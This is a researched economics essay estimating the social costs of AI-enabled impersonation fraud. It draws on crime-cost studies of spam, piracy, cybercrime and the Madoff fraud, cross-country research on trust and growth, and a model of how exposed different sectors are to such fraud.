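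A separate government survey put revenue in the British digital identity industry at about £2 billion a year, or roughly 0.07 percent of output. These firms check documents, match faces to photographs and provide reusable credentials, so this is closer to the kind of spending that impersonation should increase. The same share of the American economy would be about $21 billion. Revenue differs from domestic spending because it includes exports, leaves out checks that companies run themselves, and can count some money twice when one security firm buys from another.

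Companies that sell compliance products publish much higher figures. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity and fraud checks, has put the annual cost of financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion. That is well above the combined wages of all American compliance officers and financial examiners, many of whom don't work on financial crime. Software and other employees' time could account for the difference. But LexisNexis extrapolated the figure from a survey of financial firms and benefits if its customers believe that compliance is expensive, so it is safer to treat the figure as a high estimate.

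### What scam laws add

New laws are turning some voluntary checks into legal duties. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic payment to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Australia passed a law in 2025 that requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams.

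Refunds to scam victims are transfers, but the staff, software and payment delays that banks use to avoid paying them are resource costs. If a law leads a bank to pay £10 million in refunds and spend £3 million on new checks, the bank's accounts show £13 million, but the resource cost is £3 million plus the time its customers lose. An official assessment of the law that added the refunds to the spending on checks would overstate the cost to the economy.

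The British rule also makes a bank pay when a fraudster uses one of its accounts to receive stolen money, a cost that previously fell largely on others. This gives the bank a reason to check new customers more carefully and to recheck existing ones whose accounts suddenly receive large payments. Some of this checking may be worthwhile even if AI plays no part in the fraud. When spending rises after such a law, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the law and how much from AI impersonation, especially since growing concern about AI may have helped the law pass.

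### How much of the recent rise comes from AI

No official series separates spending on AI impersonation from other security spending, and companies' public documents reveal little about it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Fraud and scams were among the five AI risks that companies mentioned most. But the researchers estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 companies had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it described no response, so a mention is weak evidence that it spends anything. A company may also spend heavily on callbacks without mentioning them in its annual report.

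The Bureau's employment estimate for information security analysts rose by 10,100 between 2024 and 2025, which added about $1.3 billion in wages at their average pay. The number of compliance officers has grown by an average of 4.5 percent a year since 2010. At the current level, that rate would add about 18,000 officers a year, or $1.6 billion in wages. Together the two increases come to roughly $2.9 billion, or 0.01 percent of output. Even if AI impersonation were responsible for all of these new jobs, which is very unlikely, the wages added in one year would be small relative to the economy, although several such years would add up.

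This isn't a strict upper limit, because AI can also do some of an analyst's or compliance officer's work, and without impersonation these occupations might have grown more slowly or shrunk. The specialist payrolls may also miss checking done by other workers. If cheap impersonation makes the average American worker spend one more minute a week on checking, the time costs about $4.3 billion a year. That is more than the yearly growth in both payrolls, and it would add no jobs to the occupational statistics.

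## What crime has cost society for each dollar stolen

Payroll data show how many people work in guarding and checking, but not how much crime they are responding to. Another way to estimate the cost of impersonation is to start with what criminals take and work out what everyone else spends and loses as a result. The social cost ratio is this cost to society divided by the criminals' income. In the earlier example of an impostor who took $1,000 while a hundred firms paid for checks, the ratio was 5.2, and it rose to 8 once software made the impostor's work cheaper.

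Researchers have estimated both the amount stolen and the cost to society for only a few crimes. Their estimates of the cost per dollar stolen range from well under $1, when only defense is counted, to about $100.

### Spam

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that unwanted commercial email cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so each dollar they took in cost society about $100. The income figure relies on work by computer scientists who infiltrated and monitored spammers' operations, so it is better supported than most estimates of criminal income.

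Both figures are approximate. The paper's abstract gives $20 billion as the American cost, but a passage quoted in the New Statesman gives about the same sum as the worldwide cost. If $20 billion is only the American cost, the worldwide ratio must be higher than 100. But Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a blog post by someone who discussed the paper at a conference, puts the spammers' benefit at about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67.

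Most of the cost is probably users' time. Rao and Reiley estimated it by multiplying the number of spam messages that get past filters by each one's cost to the user. Digitopoly gives that number as 900,000 a day, which looks like a slip for 900 million, because each message would otherwise have to waste $30 of somebody's time to account for even half of the $20 billion. If 900 million people a day each lose three seconds (an assumed figure), valued at the $45 an hour used earlier, the cost is $12.3 billion a year, or about three-fifths of the total. Filtering and extra servers would make up the rest. Email systems needed more than five times as much server capacity as they would have without spam.

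The ratio is so high because, by the same arithmetic, spammers earned about 0.06 cents for each message that reached an inbox, while the recipient lost nearly 4 cents' worth of time.

Filtering also favored large email providers. A provider with millions of users can see the same message arrive in thousands of inboxes and use one person's complaint to protect the others. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 paper by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, suggested that Google and Microsoft might be the long-term winners from spam, as people moved to webmail with good filters. Large banks could similarly gain from AI impersonation, because they see more fraud attempts and can spread the cost of a detector over more customers.

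Anderson and colleagues also cite a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that sent a third of all spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million. The world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. A third of $1 billion is about 123 times what the owners earned, although the $2.7 million excludes what the merchants advertised in the spam made.

Rao and Reiley estimate that car theft costs society between $7 and $30 for each dollar the thief gains. If a thief gets $1,000 for a $10,000 car, $9,000 of value is lost, not counting what people spend on locks. Stolen money keeps its value, so this range is probably too high for impersonation fraud.

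### Somali piracy

Shipping contracts can show how much piracy cost the people who paid for transport. *One Kind of Lawlessness*, an early draft of a study by Besley, Fetzer and Mueller (2012), matched monthly forecasts of pirate attacks to about 24,000 contracts for ships that carry dry cargo such as ore and grain. It compared routes whose shortest path passed Somalia with other routes in the same months. When attacks surged in 2008, the price of hiring a ship rose about 10 percent more on the exposed routes.

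Somali pirates attack from small, low boats that are hard to use during the summer monsoon. After piracy surged, hiring a ship through the Gulf of Aden was about 14 percent cheaper in June to August than in March to May. Prices had no such seasonal pattern before 2008, so piracy is a much more likely cause than a general change in the shipping market.

The draft's lowest estimate of the total starts from a rise of 13.9 in the expected number of attacks per month. Each one raised prices by 0.712 percent, for a total of 9.9 percent. The average price was about 47 cents a day per ton of capacity, the average voyage took 30.3 days, and ships with a capacity of 646 million tons used the Suez Canal in 2010. The extra cost was therefore

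0.099 × $0.4726 × 30.3 × 646 million ≈ $916 million

or about $113,000 for a typical mid-sized cargo ship.

The pirates collected about $200 million in ransoms and kept about $120 million after expenses. The $120 million is a transfer, so subtracting it leaves a loss of $796 million, or $6.60 for each dollar the pirates kept. The other $80 million stays in the loss because the pirates used up resources worth that much. The loss was about $4 for each dollar of ransom they collected.

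The draft reaches its headline figure of about $1.5 billion by adding two costs to its low estimate. Including ships that crossed the wider Somali region without using the Gulf of Aden raises that estimate by about 40 percent, to $1.1 billion, and naval patrols, which governments pay for, account for the rest. The more cautious version published in 2015 put the rise in shipping costs at 8 to 12 percent and the loss at more than $630 million for the same $120 million of pirate income, a ratio of just over 5 to 1.

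All these totals apply price changes for dry-cargo ships to other kinds of ship. If piracy had not affected container ships, the extra cost in the low estimate would fall to about $396 million and the ratio to 2.3. Those figures are too low, because container lines were charging customers for piracy risk, but they show how much the result depends on ships outside the data.

Besley and colleagues compared the cost of piracy with a hypothetical tax on shipping that would pay the pirates the same $120 million. Charterers on the affected routes spent about $13.5 billion, so a tax of 0.9 percent would be enough, whereas piracy raised their costs by 10 to 30 percent. The comparison separates the cost of handing over the money from the cost of the violence and guarding that went with it. They chose this approach to avoid judging how much the pirates' own gains should count, since ransoms bring money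 to a very poor country but put it in the hands of organized criminals.

The difference arises partly because pirates have to hold a ship for a long time before its owner believes their threats. Shipowners also protect themselves separately, and a guard on one ship may just divert pirates to another, as visible precautions do in Shavell's model of theft.

### Cybercrime

The British Ministry of Defence asked for Anderson and colleagues' 2012 study after a widely doubted report put Britain's annual cost of cybercrime at £27 billion. The researchers separated three kinds of cost: victims' direct losses; indirect losses, such as the business that banks and shops lose when people distrust online payments; and defense costs, from antivirus software to policing.

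They found that tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, far more than anyone spent preventing it. Card fraud cost tens of dollars. Newer crimes, such as selling fake antivirus software, earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen, while indirect and defense costs were at least ten times that.

Anderson and colleagues' worldwide figures allow rough ratios, although they printed no totals because some entries are much weaker than others. Card fraud took $9.2 billion, and banks and merchants spent $2.4 billion on defense, or 26 cents per dollar stolen. Lost confidence among consumers and merchants cost another $30 billion, which would raise the ratio to about $3.50 per dollar stolen. Anderson and colleagues mark both the consumer and merchant confidence estimates as highly uncertain. The estimates also overstate the cost if they count the full value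 of lost sales instead of only the gains those sales would have produced.

Banks spent $1 billion on technical countermeasures to online banking fraud, 1.4 times the $690 million lost to it. Nearly half of the losses came from phishing, in which criminals typically pose as the bank. In the contest model, defense spending can't exceed losses, so the model doesn't fit this case.

Criminals earned about $2.5 billion from the newer crimes, while indirect and defense costs were about $26 billion. More than three-quarters of that cost comes from two estimates of $10 billion each, one for users cleaning up infected computers and one for firms' general defenses. The clean-up figure is a cautious adjustment of a 2007 consumer survey that the researchers call highly questionable. They say the figure for firms' defenses is probably right only in its order of magnitude. Criminals also use infected computers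 for card fraud, so the newer crimes don't account for all of this cost.

Law enforcement received only about $400 million of the $26 billion. Anderson and colleagues argue for spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching criminals. A few gangs were behind many incidents, so an arrest could protect millions of people, while a copy of antivirus software protects one computer. If they are right, a high cost per dollar stolen is partly the result of poor choices about defense. Arrests would accomplish less against AI impersonation if cheap tools let many unconnected people take it up.

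The team found similar results seven years later. According to Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Defending against the computer networks behind the newer crimes and payment fraud still cost tens of dollars per citizen. Clayton (2019), a co-author, said in a talk that summer, *Plus Ça Change*, that defense cost more than the actual losses.

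A newer estimate reverses the balance, with losses exceeding defense spending. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put losses and the cost of responding to incidents at about $400 billion a year worldwide. They put additional defense spending at about $100 billion, or 25 cents per dollar of losses and response costs. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and used global cybersecurity spending for defense. Their figures include much ordinary fraud committed online, where victims lose large sums, and leave out indirect losses. Their 90 percent range for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the 25 cents is uncertain too.

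### All crime in the United States

The broadest estimate has one of the lower ratios of other costs to dollars stolen. David Anderson's *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (2021) put the annual cost of crime at $4.71 to $5.76 trillion, or $2.86 to $3.92 trillion without the money and goods transferred from victims to criminals. The difference implies about $1.85 trillion in transfers, so each dollar transferred came with $1.50 to $2.10 of other costs.

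Those other costs include police and courts, victims' losses, private protection, fear and suffering, and time spent avoiding crime and recovering from it. Only some of this is prevention. David Anderson's 2012 estimate put the net cost of crime at $1.7 trillion. Other economists cite a figure of $480 billion from that work for private vigilance, about 28 percent of the net cost. If the same share applied to the 2021 estimate, private protection would cost $0.8 to $1.1 trillion, or 44 to 60 cents per dollar transferred. This is a rough guess, because the 2021 estimate covers kinds of cost that earlier studies left out.

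The share appears lower in Canadian figures for 2003, which Anderson and colleagues cite. Victims lost $47 billion to crime, while the justice system cost $13 billion and private defense cost $10 billion. Private defense therefore cost 21 cents for every dollar that victims lost, or 49 cents with police, courts and prisons included.

### Why the ratios differ so much

Robbery's ratio is almost as high as spam's, but for a different reason. British government figures from 2005 put the amount stolen in a typical robbery at £109. Health care, lost output, distress and criminal justice cost £7,143, or 66 times as much. Most of that comes from hurting and frightening the victim, and hardly any from locks or guards.

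| Crime | Estimate from | Taken by criminals | Other costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Rao and Reiley | $200 million | $20 billion | 100 |
| Robbery, per crime | British government, 2005 | £109 | £7,143 | 66 |
| Car theft | Rao and Reiley | Not listed | Not listed | 7–30 |
| Newer cybercrimes | Anderson and colleagues | $2.5 billion | $26 billion | 10 |
| Somali piracy, draft | Besley and colleagues | $120 million | $0.8–1.5 billion | 6.6–12 |
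| Somali piracy, published | 2015 article | $120 million | Over $630 million | Over 5 |
| Card fraud, with lost confidence | Anderson and colleagues | $9.2 billion | $32 billion | 3.5 |
| All American crime | David Anderson | $1.85 trillion | $2.9–3.9 trillion | 1.5–2.1 |
| Online banking fraud, defense only | Anderson and colleagues | $690 million | $1 billion | 1.4 |
| Card fraud, defense only | Anderson and colleagues | $9.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 0.26 |

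Among crimes without violence, the cost to society per dollar stolen depends a great deal on how many honest people bear costs for each successful crime. Every ship on the route paid more because of piracy, though pirates attacked only a few. Spam took time from nearly everyone with an email address. A tax fraud, by contrast, can take thousands of dollars from the state alone, which runs one set of checks.

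Good defense can also raise the ratio of society's costs to criminals' income, because it reduces what criminals earn. Suppose better filters cost an extra $1 billion a year, save users time worth $3 billion, and cut spammers' income from $200 million to $100 million. Society's costs fall from $20 billion to $18 billion, but the ratio rises from 100 to 180. A high ratio may therefore mean that people are wasting money on defense, or that defense is working well and leaving criminals with little income.

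### The next dollar stolen

All these ratios are averages, so they are a poor guide to what one more stolen dollar would cost. If an impostor takes another $1,000 and nobody changes how they check, the additional cost is little more than the impostor's effort and the victim's time. But if a thousand firms respond to news of the theft by calling suppliers back to verify requests, the additional cost could be millions of dollars.

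The average cost to society per dollar stolen can badly mislead when used to predict how costs will change. In the example of the clerk's thousand calls, voice cloning raises her company's spending on callbacks from nothing to $15,000, while its expected loss from theft falls from $500 to $400. Multiplying that $100 fall by any positive ratio would predict a saving, but the company's combined cost rises by $14,900.

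In the piracy draft, when Besley and colleagues used only the seasonal ups and downs after May 2008, each expected attack raised prices by much less than in their main estimate. Shipowners probably didn't undo changes to their hulls or cancel every other precaution for the few calm months of the monsoon. If so, much of the cost came with the arrival of a lasting threat, and a few more or fewer attacks changed it only slightly.

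Payment fraud loosely fits the same pattern. It more than doubled between the two cybercrime studies, while the cost of defending against the networks behind it stayed in the tens of dollars per citizen. But that cost could still have risen a lot within that range.

Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20 percent rise in cybercrime caused by AI would add about $100 billion to their $500 billion total. This assumes that defense spending rises in step with losses. They warn that nobody could detect such a rise directly from the available data, so the assumption would also be hard to check afterwards.

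### The closest match for AI impersonation

Online payment fraud, including phishing, most resembles AI impersonation. The thief poses as a customer or a bank, and banks have to check a huge number of honest payments to find the fraudulent ones. Defense cost 26 cents per dollar stolen for cards and $1.40 for online banking. Lost confidence added a further, less certain cost. These figures mostly describe banks, which have specialist staff and automated systems. A company that relies on clerks to verify payments by phone may well spend more per dollar stolen.

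Business email compromise is even more like AI impersonation, but nobody has measured how much it costs society for each dollar stolen. In 2019 Clayton predicted that it would decline in the medium term, once accountants regained the upper hand. Instead, the FBI's recorded losses rose from $1.3 billion in 2018 to $3.0 billion in 2025, so payment checks have clearly not curbed this fraud the way filters curbed spam.

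Spam is a poor comparison for large frauds. It earned a fraction of a cent per message, while the AI-related complaints in the FBI's records average about $40,000 in losses. An email filter can also miss some messages without much harm, since each wastes only a few seconds, but a bank that misses one impostor may lose a large sum.

Automated scam calls could come much closer to spam in their cost to society per dollar stolen. At the 39 cents per call measured in the 2024 phone experiment, a $1,000 theft pays for at most about 2,560 calls. If each call takes a minute of someone's time, valued at $45 an hour, the people called lose up to $1,920, or about $2 per dollar stolen. At one cent per call, the same theft would pay for 100,000 calls, and the lost time could reach $75,000. Phone companies could reduce this loss by blocking such calls, as email filters did with spam, but they would have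 to do so without blocking honest callers whose numbers people don't recognize.

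## Trust and economic growth across countries

Estimates of what a crime costs per dollar stolen rarely include the deals people turn down out of distrust, because nobody records those deals. Economists have looked for these losses by comparing economic growth in high-trust and low-trust countries. Such comparisons might suggest how much growth would slow if cheap AI impersonation lowered trust.

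Most of this research relies on one survey question. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which has covered dozens of countries since 1981, ask whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". A country's generalized trust is the share of respondents who say most people can be trusted. *Trust and Growth* (Zak and Knack, 2001) uses data in which this share ranges from 5.5 percent in Peru to 61.2 percent in Norway.

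The survey question about trust is vague, but the answers are related to what people do. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?* (2025) compared surveys with an experiment involving more than 17,000 lost wallets in 40 countries. People were more likely to report a lost wallet to its owner in countries where surveys showed higher trust.

### How trust could raise growth

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1969 that without trust, people would have to arrange costly sanctions and guarantees, and would give up many deals that benefit both sides. These two effects correspond to the costs of checking and of abandoned deals described earlier.

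Knack (2002), in *Social capital, growth and poverty*, argues that trust between strangers should help an economy most, because in a large country many worthwhile deals involve people who have never met. If they trust each other, they can do without long contracts, and managers can spend less time watching employees and suppliers. Strong trust within families or ethnic groups may do harm if it keeps people from dealing with outsiders.

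Zak and Knack turned this reasoning into a model. Each person gives their savings to a broker, who may keep part of the money, and divides their time between working and checking on the broker. People check until another hour of checking saves them as much as an hour's wage:

w = η′(e) · R · a

Here w is the wage, a is the amount invested and R is the gross return. A saver who spends time e on checking gets back a share η(e) of the investment, and η′(e) is the extra share that a little more checking recovers. For example, if an hour of checking recovers another 0.1 percent of an investment, it is worth $100 to someone with $100,000 and $10 to someone with $10,000, so at a wage of $45 an hour only the richer saver would spend that hour checking.

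The model defines a country's trust as the share of time that people do not spend checking:

trust = 1 − average e

Checking lowers output directly because it takes time away from production. Distrust also slows growth because people who expect brokers to cheat them invest less, leaving firms with less capital. If trust is low enough, people save too little for the economy to grow at all.

### The first estimates

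Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, compared 29 market economies. According to Roth (2024), in *Trust and Growth*, they found that each additional 10 percentage points of trust went with 0.82 percentage points more annual growth in income per person between 1980 and 1992. They controlled for each country's initial income, schooling and the price of investment goods. Membership in clubs and associations, another common measure of social ties, had no such link with economic performance.

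Zak and Knack extended the sample to 41 market economies, including more poor ones, and the period to 1970–92. With the same kinds of controls, they estimated that each additional point of trust was associated with 0.063 points more growth, or 0.63 points for a 10-point difference and 0.95 for a 15-point difference. Average growth in the sample was 1.88 percent a year. Investment as a share of GDP was also nearly 1 point higher for every 7 points of trust. When they controlled for investment, the growth estimate fell to 0.045, so investment statistically accounted for more than a quarter of the link between trust and growth.

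The link between trust and growth was weaker in richer countries. In an estimate that allowed for this, each point of trust was associated with 0.117 points of growth, minus 0.010 for every $1,000 of income per person in 1970. A 10-point difference in trust would go with about 1 point of growth in a country with an income of $2,000 per person, but only about 0.2 points at $10,000. The average for all 41 countries probably overstates how much trust mattered for growth in countries like the United States.

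### Whether trust causes the growth

Growth may also raise trust, since people whose incomes are rising may have less reason to cheat. Zak and Knack studied growth from 1970 to 1992, but their earliest trust data came from 1981 and some came from 1995–96. They argue that the timing matters little because trust changes slowly, and report a correlation of 0.91 between countries' trust in 1981 and in 1990–91.

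Trust can change a great deal over longer periods. Roth finds that in Greece it fell from 49.6 percent in 1985 to 9.9 percent in 2015, while in Denmark it rose from 51.7 percent in 1980 to 73.9 percent in 2015. Greece's severe depression late in that period may well have lowered trust.

To deal with reverse causation, Zak and Knack used only the part of trust that they could predict from the shares of Catholics, Muslims and Orthodox Christians in each population. Economic growth since 1970 is unlikely to have changed those shares much. The estimate fell only slightly, from 0.063 to 0.060. But if religion also affects growth through schooling or law, the estimate for trust wrongly includes those effects.

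The samples are also small. Given the uncertainty in Zak and Knack's estimate, a 10-point difference in trust could correspond to anywhere from about 0.2 to 1 point of growth. Knack and Keefer's result depended partly on including South Korea and Brazil. According to Roth, Berggren and colleagues ran 1,140 versions of the analysis in a 2008 study of 63 countries in the 1990s. After they removed outliers such as China, the link was statistically significant in only a tenth of the versions, and the average effect was half as large as in earlier work.

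Countries with high trust also tend to have honest officials and courts that enforce contracts, which could raise growth on their own. When Zak and Knack added an index of how well governments protect property rights, the estimate for trust fell by about a third, to 0.043. This may correct too much if trust helps a country build good courts, because part of the benefit of trust would then count as a benefit of courts. It may correct too little if the index leaves out other differences between countries.

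### Trust that immigrants' descendants inherited

Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, estimated past trust in countries before anyone had surveyed it there. Americans inherit part of their trust in other people from the countries their ancestors left, and that trust also depends on when those ancestors arrived. Survey answers from Swedish Americans, for example, can therefore indicate how much Swedes trusted each other when the ancestors emigrated. Later growth in Sweden should have had little effect on these Americans' trust, so reverse causation, in which growth raises trust, is much less of a concern.

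Algan and Cahuc had estimates of inherited trust for different dates, so they could compare each country with itself over time. This removes the effect of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its climate. They found that inherited trust had a sizeable effect on growth during the twentieth century. However, the comparison can't remove the effect of changing institutions, and countries' laws and governments changed enormously over the same period.

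Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, accept the link between inherited trust and growth but question how trust was measured. The estimates of inherited trust for 1935 mostly rely on tiny samples of each ethnic group. If a survey includes 30 descendants of immigrants from one country and 40 percent of them trust others, the true share could be from about 22 to 58 percent. Müller and colleagues also found many anomalies in the 2000 World Values Survey. When they used more reliable survey years, the relationship between inherited trust in 1935 and trust in the home country was much weaker. If inherited trust is a poor guide to how much people in the home country trusted others, its link with growth there is hard to interpret.

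### Correcting for missing results

Results showing that trust matters may be easier to publish than results showing that it doesn't. Xue, Reed and van Aert (2024), in *Social Capital and Economic Growth*, looked for this bias in 957 estimates from 83 studies. Social capital is broader than trust and includes the norms and networks that help people cooperate. About a third of the estimates concerned trust and similar attitudes.

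Because the studies used different units, Xue and colleagues converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which measures how closely social capital and growth (or income, in many of the studies) move together after controlling for other variables. The average was 0.175 before any correction.

Imprecise studies should overestimate the true effect about as often as they underestimate it. Here the less precise estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that many small or negative ones were never published. Xue and colleagues used this pattern to calculate what a perfectly precise study would find. Their preferred average partial correlation fell to 0.028, too small to distinguish from zero. The square of a partial correlation is the share of the remaining variation that social capital accounts for, and this share fell from about 3 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Across several correction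 methods, the average effect fell by roughly half or more.

Imprecise studies can also produce larger estimates for legitimate reasons, such as covering places where trust matters more. Adjusting for differences in data and methods gave a corrected average between 0.04 and 0.06, which is still small. The estimated effect of trust was no larger than that of other kinds of social capital. About 70 percent of the estimates were made without any attempt to address reverse causation or omitted variables, and the rest tended to be smaller.

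Trust could still matter in some cases even though its average effect is near zero. In their 2025 study, Xue and colleagues called the wide variation in effects their main finding. The effects appeared to range from strongly negative to strongly positive, and differences in region, data and method couldn't explain why.

### When more trust goes with slower growth

More trust might raise growth only up to a point and lower it beyond that. If so, positive effects in some countries and negative effects in others could average out to nearly zero. Xue and colleagues couldn't test this because they left out studies that allowed for a curved relationship.

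Roth's study did allow for one. It covers 75 economies between 1980 and 2019, and matches trust at the start of each period of about five years with growth during that period. In the preferred estimate, trust T adds

0.119 · T − 0.00134 · T²

percentage points to annual growth. The peak is at 0.119 / (2 × 0.00134), or 44.4 percent. Below that level more trust goes with faster growth, and above it with slower growth. Most countries are well below the peak, but Norway, Sweden and Denmark are far above it.

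Roth suggests several reasons why very high trust might slow growth. It may help interest groups organize and win privileges at everyone else's expense, or make people complacent and less inclined to innovate. People who trust each other can also cooperate to get around rules that benefit society.

The peak moved to 33.3 percent when Roth compared each country only with itself over time. American trust averaged 39.8 percent over the period, between the two peaks, so the estimated effect of more trust on American growth is positive with one method and negative with the other. The curved relationship also stopped being statistically significant when Roth accounted for openness to trade or for economic or financial globalization.

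The table compares a country where 39.8 percent of people trust others with one where 29.8 percent do. It shows the percentage-point difference in annual growth associated with the lower level of trust.

| Estimate | Economies | Difference in annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Knack and Keefer | 29 | −0.82 |
| Zak and Knack | 41 | −0.63 |
| Zak and Knack, equal investment | 41 | −0.45 |
| Zak and Knack, equal property rights | 41 | −0.43 |
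| Roth, preferred | 75 | −0.26 |
| Roth, each country compared with itself | 75 | +0.04 |

Roth's larger, more recent sample gives estimates much closer to zero than the early ones. For a country with about as much trust as the United States, the early estimates are probably too high, but the evidence doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

### Trust in people and trust in a voice

All these estimates concern what people think of others in general. AI impersonation directly affects the narrower question of whether a voice, a face or a document shows who someone is. The clerk described earlier may start calling suppliers back without thinking any less of people in general. Players of the listening game may have grown more suspicious of voices since 2021, but that doesn't show that they think less of the people speaking.

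In Zak and Knack's model, trust falls by definition whenever people spend more time checking, so a new rule requiring callbacks would lower it. But their data measure trust by a survey answer, which the rule might not change at all. The 0.063 estimate applies to the survey answer, so it can't be used to calculate the effect of extra checking unless the checking also changes people's answers. The link between trust and guard labor across countries is also too weak to connect checking to the survey answers.

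Countries with different levels of trust also differ in many other ways. In Zak and Knack's data, income, schooling, property rights and income inequality together account for 69 percent of the variation in trust. Voice cloning does little to change these factors, so a country that lost 10 points of trust because of it might not grow like a country where trust had always been 10 points lower.

Impersonation could still lower generalized trust somewhat. Someone who gets fake calls every week may tell an interviewer that "you can't be too careful" even if they think most people are honest. Repeated contact with impostors may also lower people's opinion of strangers. The effect of earlier frauds on trust can help show how far such suspicion spreads.

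### What people did after the Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff's investment firm ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that uses new clients' money to pay existing ones. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, and a court later ordered $17 billion in restitution. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, used court records to find where the victims lived, then compared what happened to investment advisers and banks in areas with many victims and areas with few.

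People in areas affected by Madoff's fraud withdrew about $363 billion from advisers who had nothing to do with him. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5 percent of the withdrawals. Advisers whose clients lived in the more affected areas were over 40 percent more likely to close. The money had not returned four years later.

The collapse came during the financial crisis, when many people were moving their savings to safer places. Gurun and colleagues accounted for local house prices, and found similar results when they compared areas alike in wealth, age and religion. Areas with many victims showed no such pattern before the fraud became public. The crisis is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may have made people react more strongly to the fraud.

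Deposits rose by about 4 percent at bank branches in areas with more victims, and at least 27 percent of the withdrawn money, or about $98 billion, went into banks. People had become wary of investment advisers but still trusted banks with their savings. Similarly, a company that stops relying on voices to confirm identity may rely more on callbacks or digital signatures without doing less business.

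In Gallup surveys, people more exposed to the fraud lost more confidence in the criminal justice system, but only those with a college education or higher incomes. Gurun and colleagues did not measure whether the fraud also reduced trust in people generally.

Madoff's clients also had better reason to become suspicious of people than most victims of impersonation do. He was the person they had trusted, and many of them had chosen him partly because he belonged to the same Jewish community. When an impostor copies the voice of a supplier's bookkeeper, the clerk who takes the call learns that phone calls are unreliable, but she has no new reason to doubt the supplier, because the real bookkeeper did nothing wrong.

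The effect of the Madoff fraud on bank deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch, and withdrawals from advisers were concentrated where many Jewish people lived. Gurun and colleagues conclude that distrust spread mainly through personal connections. Victims of AI impersonation are more scattered, and some companies keep quiet about their losses, as Fideuram did for months, so a similar local shock is less likely. But cheap calls can reach people everywhere, so distrust could spread through direct experience as well as personal connections.

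Advisers who also offered financial planning, and so had more personal contact with clients, lost less money. A close relationship may protect a business when trust in its industry falls. But voice cloning could weaken that protection where the relationship depends on phone calls.

### Why growth losses and guarding costs overlap

Low trust slows growth partly because people spend resources on guards and checks. Adding that spending to an estimate of the growth lost to lower trust would therefore count some of the same resources twice, even if the estimate were reliable.

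Suppose people spend 1 percent of their working time on checking, and new kinds of fraud raise this to 3 percent. If output depends only on the time people spend producing, it falls by about 2 percent. A comparison with a more trusting country would show this 2 percent as the cost of lower trust. Adding the extra checking time, valued at people's wages, would count the same loss twice and give a total of about 4 percent.

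Abandoned deals create the same problem, because the missing output already lowers measured growth.

The overlap is partial because some guarding doesn't lower GDP, including what customers do in their free time and the security that households and governments buy. Someone could add the value of both to an estimate based on growth without counting anything twice.

Low trust may also slow growth in ways unrelated to guarding. Ponzetto and Troiano (2025), in *Social Capital, Government Expenditures, and Growth*, find that places with more social capital spend a larger share of output on public education. They argue this is because voters there choose better politicians and give them better incentives. However, it is hard to see why fake phone calls would make governments spend less on schools.

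The early estimates are so large that the cost of guarding and checking probably explains only a small part of them. Zak and Knack's estimate implies that annual growth is 0.63 points lower when trust is 10 points lower. Over 22 years, that would leave output about 13 percent lower. The wages of all American security guards, compliance officers, fraud examiners and similar workers counted earlier equal about 0.5 percent of output. Even if the true cost is several times that, most of a 13 percent gap would have to come from lower investment, lost trade and other effects of distrust, or from differences between countries that trust did not cause.

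## Which sectors are most exposed

Country averages don't show the individual decisions that impostors try to influence, such as whether a bank releases a payment, which applicant a recruiter chooses, or whether a grandfather answers the phone. Some of these decisions move large sums based on a voice, while others involve little money but happen millions of times a day.

### Five tests of exposure

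Suppose an organization handles n requests a year and a share q of them come from impostors. Each impostor gets past the existing check with probability s and takes an amount V, of which the victim later recovers a share r. The expected loss for the year is

n · q · s · V · (1 − r)

Three tests of exposure come from this formula: the value riding on one remote decision (V), the reliance on voices, faces, documents or writing as proof (AI raises s only where people accept such proof), and whether the act can be reversed (r). The other two are who bears the loss and what a stronger check costs. If a check that stops every impostor costs c per request, the organization gains by buying it only when

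b · q · s · V · (1 − r) > c

where b is the share of the loss that the organization itself bears.

A hypothetical bank handles $10,000 transfers. One request in 1,000 is fake, 80 percent of the fakes succeed, and victims recover a fifth of the money. The expected loss is $6.40 per request, so a $2 check is worth buying if the bank bears the whole loss. A bank that bears only a tenth of the loss would save 64 cents per request and has no financial reason to buy the check.

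A sector's exposure to losses can differ greatly from its exposure to checking costs, because checking costs, n · c, depend on the total number of requests, not on how many are fake.

### Banks and payment services

Many banks open accounts using a selfie and a photographed identity card, and some recognize customers by voice. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit warned that criminals were using AI-altered documents and pictures to get past such checks. Customers also have to judge whether a caller really works for the bank. In WSB-TV's *Scammer posed as bank employee, stole $9,500* (2026), a college student gave an impostor the information needed to get into his Wells Fargo account, and the bank declined to repay him.

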